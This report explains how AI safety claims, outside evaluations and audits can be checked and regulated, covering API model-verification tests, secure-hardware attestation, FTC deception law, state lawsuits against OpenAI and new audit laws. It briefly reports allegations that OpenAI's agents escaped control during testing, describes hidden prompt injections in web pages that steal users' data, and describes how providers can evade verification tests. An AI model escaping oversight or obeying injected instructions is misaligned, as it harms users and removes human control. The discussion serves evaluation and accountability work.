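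The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, the results they must achieve, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

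Under both systems, changes are easier to make if they were planned in advance. The main difference is that the FDA examines the plan and its pass marks before the changes happen, whereas in the EU the provider of most high-risk systems assesses its own system and decides whether an unplanned change is substantial. The FDA's approach is easier for outsiders to check, but it suits a device with a narrow purpose better than a chatbot that people use for almost anything.

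A general-purpose assistant would usually fall outside both rules, but its developer can still borrow from them by publishing the changes it expects to make, the tests it will run after each one and the results that would count as passing. If a change failed its test or wasn't in the plan, the developer would stop applying the old result to the current product until someone had retested it.

### Can outsiders tell which model they are using?

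All of this depends on the developer being honest about what it has changed. Customers who use a model through an API see only its answers, and a company other than the developer may run that API. Many firms run open-weight models for customers, and some resell access to other companies' closed models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes systematic audits of these resellers as largely absent.

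Asking the model what it is doesn't work well. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three other models a system prompt saying they were Meta's LLaMA, and their answers mostly repeated this. Even without such a prompt, models' answers usually gave only the family name and developer, not the exact version.

A better method is to compare many answers statistically. Gao and colleagues collect one batch of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the API, using the same prompts. They then measure how similar the answers are, by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word), and calculate

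distance = (average similarity within batch A) + (average similarity within batch B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

If both batches came from the same model, answers from different batches should be about as similar as answers from the same batch, so the distance will be close to zero. To see whether a larger distance could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the answers between the batches many times and recalculate the distance each time.

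Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save money) and watermarking, using about ten answers to each of 25 prompts. They applied it to 31 services that offered Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave answers that didn't match those produced by the weights Meta had released. Some differed from Meta's model as much as a different model would. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the research before publication.

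Most of those providers may have had innocent reasons, such as a faster way of running the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) explains that answers depend on the model, the requested settings and the provider's software, so simple comparisons can mislead even when the provider is honest. A dishonest provider can also evade the test. Cai and colleagues found that if a provider answered only 20% of requests with a quantised model, the test did no better than chance. A provider could instead recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

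The method's biggest limit for these claims is that it needs a trusted copy of the model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a different statistical test but also requires a reference model that the auditor can fully access. Outsiders can't get one for a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. But if the developer's contract allowed it, an evaluator with early access could save answers during its tests and compare them with the public model's answers after launch. If the settings were the same, this would show whether the two versions behaved differently.

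Customers can also compare an API's current outputs with its earlier ones. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each of several possible tokens. These numbers vary a little from one request to the next, so the researchers average them over repeated requests and test whether the averages have shifted.

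The method could detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, though it missed some small changes. Checking a service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found signs of dozens of changes, including 11 among 71 services from the provider Chutes. But only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned log probabilities.

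The alarm also doesn't show what changed. New hardware could set it off as easily as new training, and neither necessarily affects safety. The alarm is best used as a reason to question the provider and rerun the tests. Some changes do matter. In 2025, modified system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, three times. The company blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

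### Signed records and secure hardware

A developer can give stronger evidence with a signed version record. To make one, it runs the model's weights through a hash function, which produces a short code that changes if even one number in the weights changes. It can do the same for the system prompt and filter settings, then sign, date and publish the codes. If the evaluator's report contains the same codes, readers know that the developer claims to be selling the system the evaluator tested.

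The record commits the developer to a precise statement that an auditor with internal access or a court could later check. It doesn't prove that the API is running that system, because customers can't see the weights and so can't calculate the code themselves.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The process has three main steps:

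1. The developer loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads its encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets.
2. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to the hashes of the model, the test software and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.
3. When a customer later sends a prompt, another sealed area checks that the model's hash matches the log and returns the answer with a signed proof.

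Swapping the model after the audit would break the match. The approach would also catch honest mistakes, such as accidentally releasing the wrong version.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small, compressed Llama model at about two tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The gap was mostly because the sealed area used general-purpose processors. Cai and colleagues ran a similar small model in a sealed area on an Nvidia graphics processor and lost less than 3% of its total output when serving 64 requests at once. But in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues wrote that such systems couldn't yet spread a model over several graphics processors, as the largest models require.

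Customers would still have to trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. The proof also covers only what is inside the sealed area. If the filters and tools run elsewhere, the developer could switch them off and the check would still show a match. Signing the result of a poor test doesn't make it more reliable. The main obstacle for now is that customers can't require any of this, so developers have to choose to offer it.

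### The invented developer's update

The version of the assistant that the evaluator tested may differ from the one the developer launched and the one it sells now. A signed record could show whether the tested and launched versions were the same. Without one, a customer can ask for the version numbers and dates, and for a list of what changed between testing and launch.

After the model update, the 300 prompts should at least be run again. Another clean run would support the same modest bound on the failure rate as before, but it wouldn't show that the new version was as safe as the old one. If the new version failed five times, the difference from the earlier clean run would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the developer could no longer accurately claim "no failures" for its product.

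Repeating the prompts would reveal almost nothing about web browsing, because the evaluator sent them to a model that couldn't open a web page. The new danger is prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a page and the assistant follows them, perhaps sending a user's private information to a stranger. To test for this, an evaluator would have to build pages with hidden instructions and let the assistant visit them during ordinary tasks.

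It should also try each attack more than once, since real attackers can. OpenAI reports that when Gray Swan tested Astra this way, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The invented developer has no such figure for its assistant. If it can't get one soon, it could let customers switch browsing off. That would remove the untested feature, but customers would still have an updated model that nobody outside the company has examined.

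## Applying the law on deceptive claims

The invented developer's sales page could break the law even where no AI statute bans false statements. Laws on misleading advertising cover almost every product, and they apply to "independently audited and certified safe" much as they do to a car maker's fuel consumption figure. In the United States, the main federal law is the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" and which the FTC used against TRUSTe.

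### The deception test

The FTC explained in a 1983 policy statement how it identifies deception. It asks three questions:

1. Did the company say something, leave something out or do something that is likely to mislead people?
2. Would it mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances?
3. Was it material, meaning likely to affect what those consumers buy or do?

The FTC answers the first question by considering the overall impression an advertisement gives, so a true sentence can be deceptive. Kraft once advertised that each of its cheese slices had five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the milk's calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements led consumers to expect as much calcium as in five ounces of milk, and in 1992 a federal appeals court agreed.

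A company doesn't have to mention everything it knows, but an omission can be deceptive if it changes the meaning of what the company did say. For example, if an outside evaluator tested a different version from the one on sale, a developer that advertises the test may need to say so.

The reasonable consumer in the second question isn't an expert and may read only the headline. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. The FTC can act even if only a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled, though it ignores far-fetched interpretations.

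On the third question, the FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety are material. A developer that advertised a safety certificate would therefore have to show that its customers didn't care about it. That would be difficult, since the developer presumably mentioned the certificate to attract them.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it typically obtains an order against repeating the claim, and can then seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, but every state has its own law against deceptive practices, and most of these laws allow private suits.

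### Evidence before advertising

An advertiser must have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before making it. The FTC calls the supporting evidence *substantiation*. A developer that advertises its assistant as safe and commissions its first safety test a month later has broken the rule, even if the assistant does well on the test.

How much evidence a company needs for a claim depends partly on how the claim is worded. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation, a company that writes "tests prove" or "experts recommend" must have at least the support it describes. If the advertisement doesn't mention specific support, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would expect.

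AI evaluation has few agreed standards, so a developer might argue that nobody knows how much evidence experts would expect for "safe". That argument has some force when the developer claims only that its product is safe, but it is much weaker when the developer says "audited", because that tells customers what kind of evidence it holds.

### When a test result becomes an endorsement

If a developer uses an evaluator's findings to sell a product, the findings may count as an endorsement. The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, define an endorsement as any marketing message that consumers are likely to think reflects the views or findings of a person or organisation other than the advertiser. The Guides don't have the force of law, but they describe how the FTC applies the deception test.

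An endorser presented as an expert must have the relevant expertise and must have used it in examining the product. That examination must be at least as thorough as other experts would normally need to support the same conclusion. The advertiser can put the conclusion in its own words but can't distort it. A developer would probably break this rule if it reported "we found no failures on these prompts" as "experts confirm our model is safe."

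The advertiser also has to disclose any connection that could affect the endorser's credibility and that the audience wouldn't expect. In one of the Guides' examples, a drug company pays a substantial share of the cost of a study that an outside research organisation designs and runs. The company should still disclose the payment if it advertises the findings. So an AI developer can't leave out a payment just because the evaluator chose its own methods. If Anthropic used Faculty's findings in its marketing, it might also have to disclose its partnership with Accenture, Faculty's parent company.

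In 2014 the home security company ADT settled FTC charges over this kind of omission. It had paid three experts more than $300,000 to promote its products, and the FTC said the experts appeared on television and elsewhere as if they were independent reviewers.

The Guides also allow an advertiser to use an expert's endorsement only while it has good reason to believe the expert still holds that view. The advertiser must check at reasonable intervals, and a material change to the product is one reason to check sooner. This rule seems well suited to software that changes every few weeks. Under it, a developer that has retrained its model should ask the evaluator whether it still stands by its findings before quoting them again.

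### The invented claim under the FTC test

The developer's sales page makes at least four claims, counting those it only implies.

| Words | What many customers would understand | What the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| "independently" | The evaluator decided what to report | A report that the developer paid for and could edit |
| "audited" | Examiners had set criteria and enough evidence to judge the assistant against them | Ten working days of API access and 300 prompts |
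| "certified safe" | A certifier concluded that the assistant is safe | A certificate for how the company manages AI |
| The phrase as a whole | All this applies to the assistant now on sale | Tests of a pre-release model, before an update and the addition of web browsing |

"Certified safe" is the hardest claim to defend, because no certifier reached a conclusion about the assistant's safety. The claim is express and concerns safety, so the FTC would presume it is material. The developer also lacks substantiation, because it doesn't have the certifier's conclusion it says it has.

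"Independently" is nearly as hard to defend. The developer didn't disclose the payment, and its right to edit the report matters even more to the report's credibility. The developer could point out that the evaluator was a separate company, but that is only one reasonable meaning of the word.

The developer has a better argument about "audited", because the AI industry uses the word loosely. But the FTC would ask how customers understand it, which a survey could help settle. If most customers took "audited" to mean "tested by outsiders", the developer might win on that word and still lose on the phrase as a whole.

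For the six weeks before the model update, the evaluator's findings may have been a fair guide to the assistant, if the launched version was close enough to the one tested. After the update, the developer kept advertising those findings without knowing whether they still held, which weakened its legal position even though the sales page hadn't changed.

### Three FTC cases about AI products

The three closest FTC cases concern claims about how well narrower AI products work. All three companies settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

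In a December 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, lacked evidence for claims that its software was among the most accurate on the market, had "zero gender or racial bias" and couldn't be fooled by a photo. The company had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and created variants of them. Under the settlement, the company must have competent and reliable testing before it makes such claims about accuracy or bias again.

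Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, wrote separately about the word "bias". He pointed out that people define it in several ways, and that IntelliVision hadn't said which it meant. The company therefore needed evidence for every reasonable meaning consumers might give the claim. By the same reasoning, a developer that writes "safe" without saying which harms it means would need evidence for every reasonable meaning of that word.

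Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The model behind the tool had been trained to classify academic writing, but the company promoted it for a much wider range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. This is the mismatch between test and use described earlier, and it shows that a company can face FTC action for quoting a figure without the conditions under which it holds. Workado had to email customers about the settlement and stop making unsupported claims.

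Evolv makes scanners that use AI to look for weapons at the entrances of schools, stadiums and other buildings. The FTC sued it in November 2024 over claims that the scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless items, and do so more accurately, quickly and cheaply than metal detectors. In one incident in the complaint, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife, and a student was then stabbed at school. The settlement bars Evolv from making unsupported claims about the scanners and let some schools cancel their contracts.

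The FTC's charges concerned the scanners' performance, while the reports that Evolv had exaggerated outside testing came from the press. In 2022 the BBC reported that a US sports security centre had tested the scanners and found that they missed large knives in 42% of 24 walk-throughs. That result appeared in a private report but not in the public version. In 2024 the BBC reported that Evolv had claimed a British government security agency had tested its technology. The agency said it didn't do that kind of testing. Evolv then named a private firm as the tester. The firm told the BBC that it had tested the scanners, but that it was wrong to say it had "validated" them.

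These reports are closer to the invented claim than anything the FTC alleged, but they aren't findings by a regulator. The FTC case shows that an AI company can face action for overstating how well its product works. It is less clear how the FTC would treat an exaggerated account of a real outside test of an AI system, though the Endorsement Guides give a good indication.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

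On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the suits accuse OpenAI of advertising ChatGPT as safe even though its design put children and other vulnerable people at serious risk.

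Most of the statements at issue are broad. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* quotes Idaho's allegation that OpenAI misled people into believing that ChatGPT is a "safe, teen-appropriate tool that puts safety first". FOX 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports that Arizona also cites the app's 13+ rating in Apple's App Store, which represents that sexual content, violence and drug references are infrequent.

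Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* reports a further allegation that OpenAI misled users into thinking ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing. Of the reported allegations, this is the closest to one about outside testing, but none involves OpenAI lying about what an outside evaluator had done.

Idaho also argues in its complaint that the alleged deception would be material because OpenAI's safety message led people to trust and rely on ChatGPT more, which brought the company more users, personal data and revenue. To win on this point, the state would need to show that the message could influence ordinary users, who may have chosen ChatGPT mainly because it was popular or free.

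OpenAI responded that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many other AI products lack. It said it would keep working with experts on further safeguards. In these responses, OpenAI doesn't explain what evidence it had for its safety statements when it made them. Timing may matter because, as Outlook India notes, citing the Associated Press, the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections. The states reply that extra safeguards don't prove the chatbot is safe now.

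The states want penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, as Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports. Arkansas has also asked for limits on advanced AI testing and on self-improving models until more safeguards are in place, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*.

Florida had sued earlier, in June. According to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*, the state's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental-controls page, which says ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", followed by the words "Not so". Texas has also sued, accusing OpenAI of marketing an undertrained product as reliable and safe, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

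### California's case

California's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its experimental testing took place under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). These assurances were about OpenAI's own testing, and the reported allegations don't include any false claim of outside approval.

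The state's main evidence appears to be the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's admissions. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

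If the allegations are accurate, OpenAI would have difficulty defending "constant oversight", because a court can compare the claim with monitoring records. NPR notes that OpenAI has already admitted it didn't monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. "Strict controls" would be easier to defend, because OpenAI could say that it had them and its agents got past them. The statement would then be true but less reassuring than it sounded.

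OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he called the company's response to the break-in extensive and transparent. California, however, accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiries.

The Vanguard USA reports that Pusateri defended OpenAI by saying it had commissioned and published "a separate independent report" on the incident. If he meant the investigation by METR and Redwood, "independent" needs some explanation, because OpenAI commented on the draft and redacted the report. A court that relied on the report would have good reason to ask what OpenAI had removed.

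California brought part of its case under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Under this law, a statement can be fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. It also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on these allegations or on those in the eight states' suits.

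### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the inquiry concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. In mid-October the agency subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The subpoenas cover marketing materials, security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, which relied partly on an anonymous source quoted by Axios.

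The request for marketing materials suggests the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. Those materials could easily include claims about outside evaluators, but the agency hasn't said so. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing CBS News, says the FTC also plans to request information from METR. The agency may only want METR's evidence about the incidents. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) noted at the start of October that the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violation.

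### The EU's outright bans

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a general standard much like the FTC's. A misleading practice is illegal if it is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they otherwise wouldn't. The directive lists the results of tests on a product among the things a trader can mislead people about. Courts and authorities can also require a trader to produce evidence for its factual claims.

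The directive's Annex I adds a list of practices that are always unfair, so an authority doesn't have to show that they would affect anyone's decision. Two of them concern outside approval:

- Point 2 bans displaying a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent without the necessary authorisation.
- Point 4 bans claiming that a public or private body has approved, endorsed or authorised a trader or product when it hasn't. It also bans making such a claim without complying with the terms of the approval.

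A developer that copied a certifier's badge onto its website without authorisation would break point 2. The invented developer has a real certificate, so it is more at risk of breaking point 4. The certifier approved its management system, but customers would take "certified safe" to mean that somebody approved the assistant. Even if the developer meant only the management system, the claim would probably still break the terms of the approval, because certifiers don't let clients use such a certificate to imply that a product is certified.

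"Independently audited" fits less obviously under point 4, since an audit can end without any approval. An authority would more likely use the general test. The directive also protects only consumers. A developer that sold its assistant solely to businesses would fall under a separate EU directive on misleading advertising, which has no such list of banned practices.

### Certification marks and company shares

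In US trademark law, a certification mark is a sign that its owner lets other businesses use to show that their goods or services meet the owner's standards. The owner must control how those businesses use the mark and can't use it on its own goods or services. A developer therefore couldn't properly register "Certified Safe AI" as a certification mark and put it on its own assistant. An applicant must file its standards with the US trademark office, but registration doesn't mean the office considers those standards demanding.

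If a company displays a mark without permission, the mark's owner can sue. A competitor that loses business may be able to sue for false advertising. Consumers can't sue under the federal trademark statute, so they depend on certifiers, competitors and public authorities to act.

Exaggerating a genuine certificate can lead to a lawsuit. Security University, a training company, advertised an instructor as a "Master CISSP". He did hold the CISSP, an information security qualification, but the organisation that awards it had no "master" level. In 2016 a federal appeals court revived the organisation's trademark suit against the company. An AI developer that goes from saying "our AI management system is certified" to "our AI is certified safe" similarly claims something the certifier never granted.

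Securities law applies when a company makes such claims to people who buy its shares. US Rule 10b-5 bars a company from making a false statement of material fact, or omitting a fact needed to keep its other statements from misleading investors. The rule covers private companies as well as listed ones. Unlike the FTC, investors who sue under it have to show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Investors don't have to show this when they sue over a false statement in the registration document for a public share offering.

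This could soon matter for AI developers. According to West Virginia's complaint, OpenAI has postponed its public offering until 2027 and might be valued at a trillion dollars. If OpenAI mentioned outside safety evaluations in its offering document without disclosing a limit on their scope, investors could sue over the omission. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pursues exaggerated claims about AI. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid it a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI.

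### Is a vague claim a safe one?

A company accused of deception can argue that its statement was *puffery*, meaning praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. Mondaq's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* describes an investor lawsuit in California over a software company's statements about its AI. The court dismissed the case, finding that some statements were predictions with proper warnings and others, such as "we feel good about our ability to compete", were too vague to give any particular impression.

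OpenAI might say the same about "built with safety in mind". The phrase describes an intention, and almost any developer could use it. But Florida will presumably point out that it appeared on a page for parents deciding whether to let their children use the product. A court may find that the phrase means more there than in a speech to investors.

The defence wouldn't help the invented developer much. Customers can reasonably take both claims as facts, because whether an audit happened or a certifier reached a conclusion is not a matter of opinion. "We care about safety" would be much closer to puffery. This gives developers an incentive to keep their safety claims vague, since the vaguest claims are the hardest to challenge, even though they give customers the least information.

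### Disclosure, good faith and expert buyers

The hypothetical developer might add a footnote saying that the certificate covers only its management system. A disclosure can help if customers will notice and understand it before they buy, and if it limits the main claim without contradicting it. "Tested by an outside firm", followed immediately by the date and version, would probably be acceptable. But in the FTC's view, fine print can't correct a false headline. A footnote saying that no one had certified the assistant's safety would contradict "certified safe", and many customers would never read it.

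The developer could also say that it relied on the evaluator in good faith. If an evaluator with a good record had written "we audited this assistant and consider it safe for home use", and the developer had quoted this accurately and had no reason to doubt the work, the report might be a reasonable basis for the claim. Good faith alone isn't a defence under the FTC Act, because the FTC doesn't have to prove intent, but it can affect how severe the consequences are. Good faith matters more under Rule 10b-5, where an honest mistake usually isn't enough for liability.

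The facts don't favour the hypothetical developer here either. It knew how short the test was, could edit the report, and knew that it had since changed the product. A developer can rely only on conclusions that its evaluator reached, and this evaluator never called the assistant safe.

Finally, the developer may say that its customers are experts who understood the limits of the test. The FTC does consider the audience. Under its policy statement, for example, it would judge a prescription drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. Security specialists might know that an "audit" of an AI model often means a few days of prompts. But a public sales page also reaches people who don't know this, and even a specialist can't tell from the page that the developer had the right to edit the report.

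The FTC can also act against companies that sell to organisations. Evolv's customers included school districts, which buy security equipment regularly and could have asked for test results.

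## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Consumer law can punish a developer for misdescribing an audit, but it doesn't require one. Several newer laws and agreements deal directly with outside examinations of AI, and developers will probably mention them in their marketing. The names of these laws and agreements can mislead customers, because most don't require an audit.

| Instrument | Is an outside examination compulsory? | What the developer must publish about it | Highest penalty | Start |
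|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | No | How far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No | No audit report | $1 million for a first violation | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yes, an annual audit | A summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Act: 1 January 2027; audits: 1 January 2028 |
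| SB 813 (California) | No, but the state will designate verifiers that companies can hire | Nothing | No fine, but a verifier can lose its designation | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| AB 1405 (California) | No, but auditors doing certain work must register | Nothing | No fixed fine, but an auditor can lose its registration | 1 January 2029 |
| EU Code of Practice | No, but signatories must explain why they have no outside evaluation | A summary, in some cases | Fines under the AI Act, not the Code | July 2025 |
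| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | Not law | Nothing | None | None |
| White House Accord | No, but signatories promise one | No duty reported | None | Signed 29 September 2026 |

### Disclosure without an audit

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law does not cover a start-up that builds an assistant on another company's model without training one.

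A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk that includes its approach to using third parties. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by writing "none". The law doesn't define a third-party evaluator or specify how much detail a developer must give about the extent of their involvement, so a sentence naming two firms might be enough.

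If the framework promises outside testing, though, a large developer that skips it breaks the law. This makes the promise more reliable but also gives developers a reason to promise less.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's frontier models, or about how the developer manages that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

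A developer would therefore risk breaking this law by falsely claiming that outside experts had found its model unable to help make a nerve agent. A false claim that auditors had found its chatbot suitable for teenagers would usually fall under consumer law instead.

The ban doesn't apply to a developer's statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer sincerely believed that an evaluator had cleared its model but never read the report, that belief would be hard to call reasonable. A developer with good reason to rely on the report would probably be covered even if the evaluator was wrong.

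Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on how serious the violation is. The penalty clause names only large developers, although part of the ban covers smaller ones too. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, so bad publicity may well be the stronger deterrent.

The law's definitions also affect what a developer can truthfully say about its record. Goyal and colleagues point out that the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" narrowly. OpenAI could therefore leave the break-in out of a count of "critical safety incidents under California law", which would mislead most customers.

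New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Like California, New York bans materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The Act leaves the choice of any outside evaluator to the developer. Some details may change, because a new state office can make rules under the Act, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

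California and New York both considered requiring audits. *AI Audits*, a 2025 memo comparing AI laws and bills, says that an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, but a September 2025 amendment removed this requirement. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required an annual audit, including a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final Act doesn't require a third-party audit.

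According to the memo, laws without audits are easier to implement and put fewer trade secrets at risk, but they leave the public dependent on the developer's own statements and allow the state to act only afterwards. The bans on false statements help, but an attorney general first has to find out that a statement is false, which is much harder if no outsider has looked at the records.

### The Illinois audit

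*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law requires an audit of the company's compliance, not tests of its models, so NPR was right about model tests when it wrote that autumn that no law mandated third-party evaluations.

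The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the results, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

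The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may restrict copying and note-taking or insist that the auditor read documents on its premises. The auditor's report has to cover:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the relevant section of the Act, and any material deviations
- the company's internal controls
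- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the people who did the work and any conflicts of interest they had.

The developer must post a summary and a redacted copy of the report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. It must also describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that material. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions in their summer pilot at OpenAI, so readers of an Illinois report should be better informed about what was removed.

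The Washington Examiner's headline, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, is misleading about the law. The auditor must determine whether the developer wrote a suitable framework, followed it and published the required information, but doesn't have to test a model. A clean report, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, therefore wouldn't show that the company's models are safe.

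The section that the auditor checks also bans false statements, with the same good-faith exception as California's law. Read literally, the Act therefore requires the auditor to consider whether the developer has told the truth about catastrophic risk, which could include its claims about earlier outside tests. This check may be one of the audit's most useful functions if auditors take it seriously.

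An earlier Illinois bill, HB 3506, was stricter in some ways. *AI Audits* notes that it would have required auditors to identify passages in a safety protocol that were too unclear to tell whether the developer had complied. SB 315 doesn't list this among the audit report's contents, so a developer with vague commitments may have an easier audit than one with precise ones. HB 3506 would also have given the attorney general an unredacted report. SB 315 gives officials access "with redactions", although another provision covers unredacted copies they hold, which suggests they may sometimes get one.

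SB 315 doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Faculty could audit Anthropic. Faculty's parent company, Accenture, has a large business partnership with Anthropic but may own none of its shares. The Act also doesn't define "substantially complied". It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which are well established for company accounts but not for AI safety. It doesn't set the period each audit must cover or a deadline for finishing it, so the first reports could appear well after January 2028.

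According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the Act. An auditor's finding that a developer broke the rules isn't itself a penalty, but it would give the attorney general a good starting point for enforcement.

### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. *AI Audits* explains that this report should include any available results from independent external evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none.

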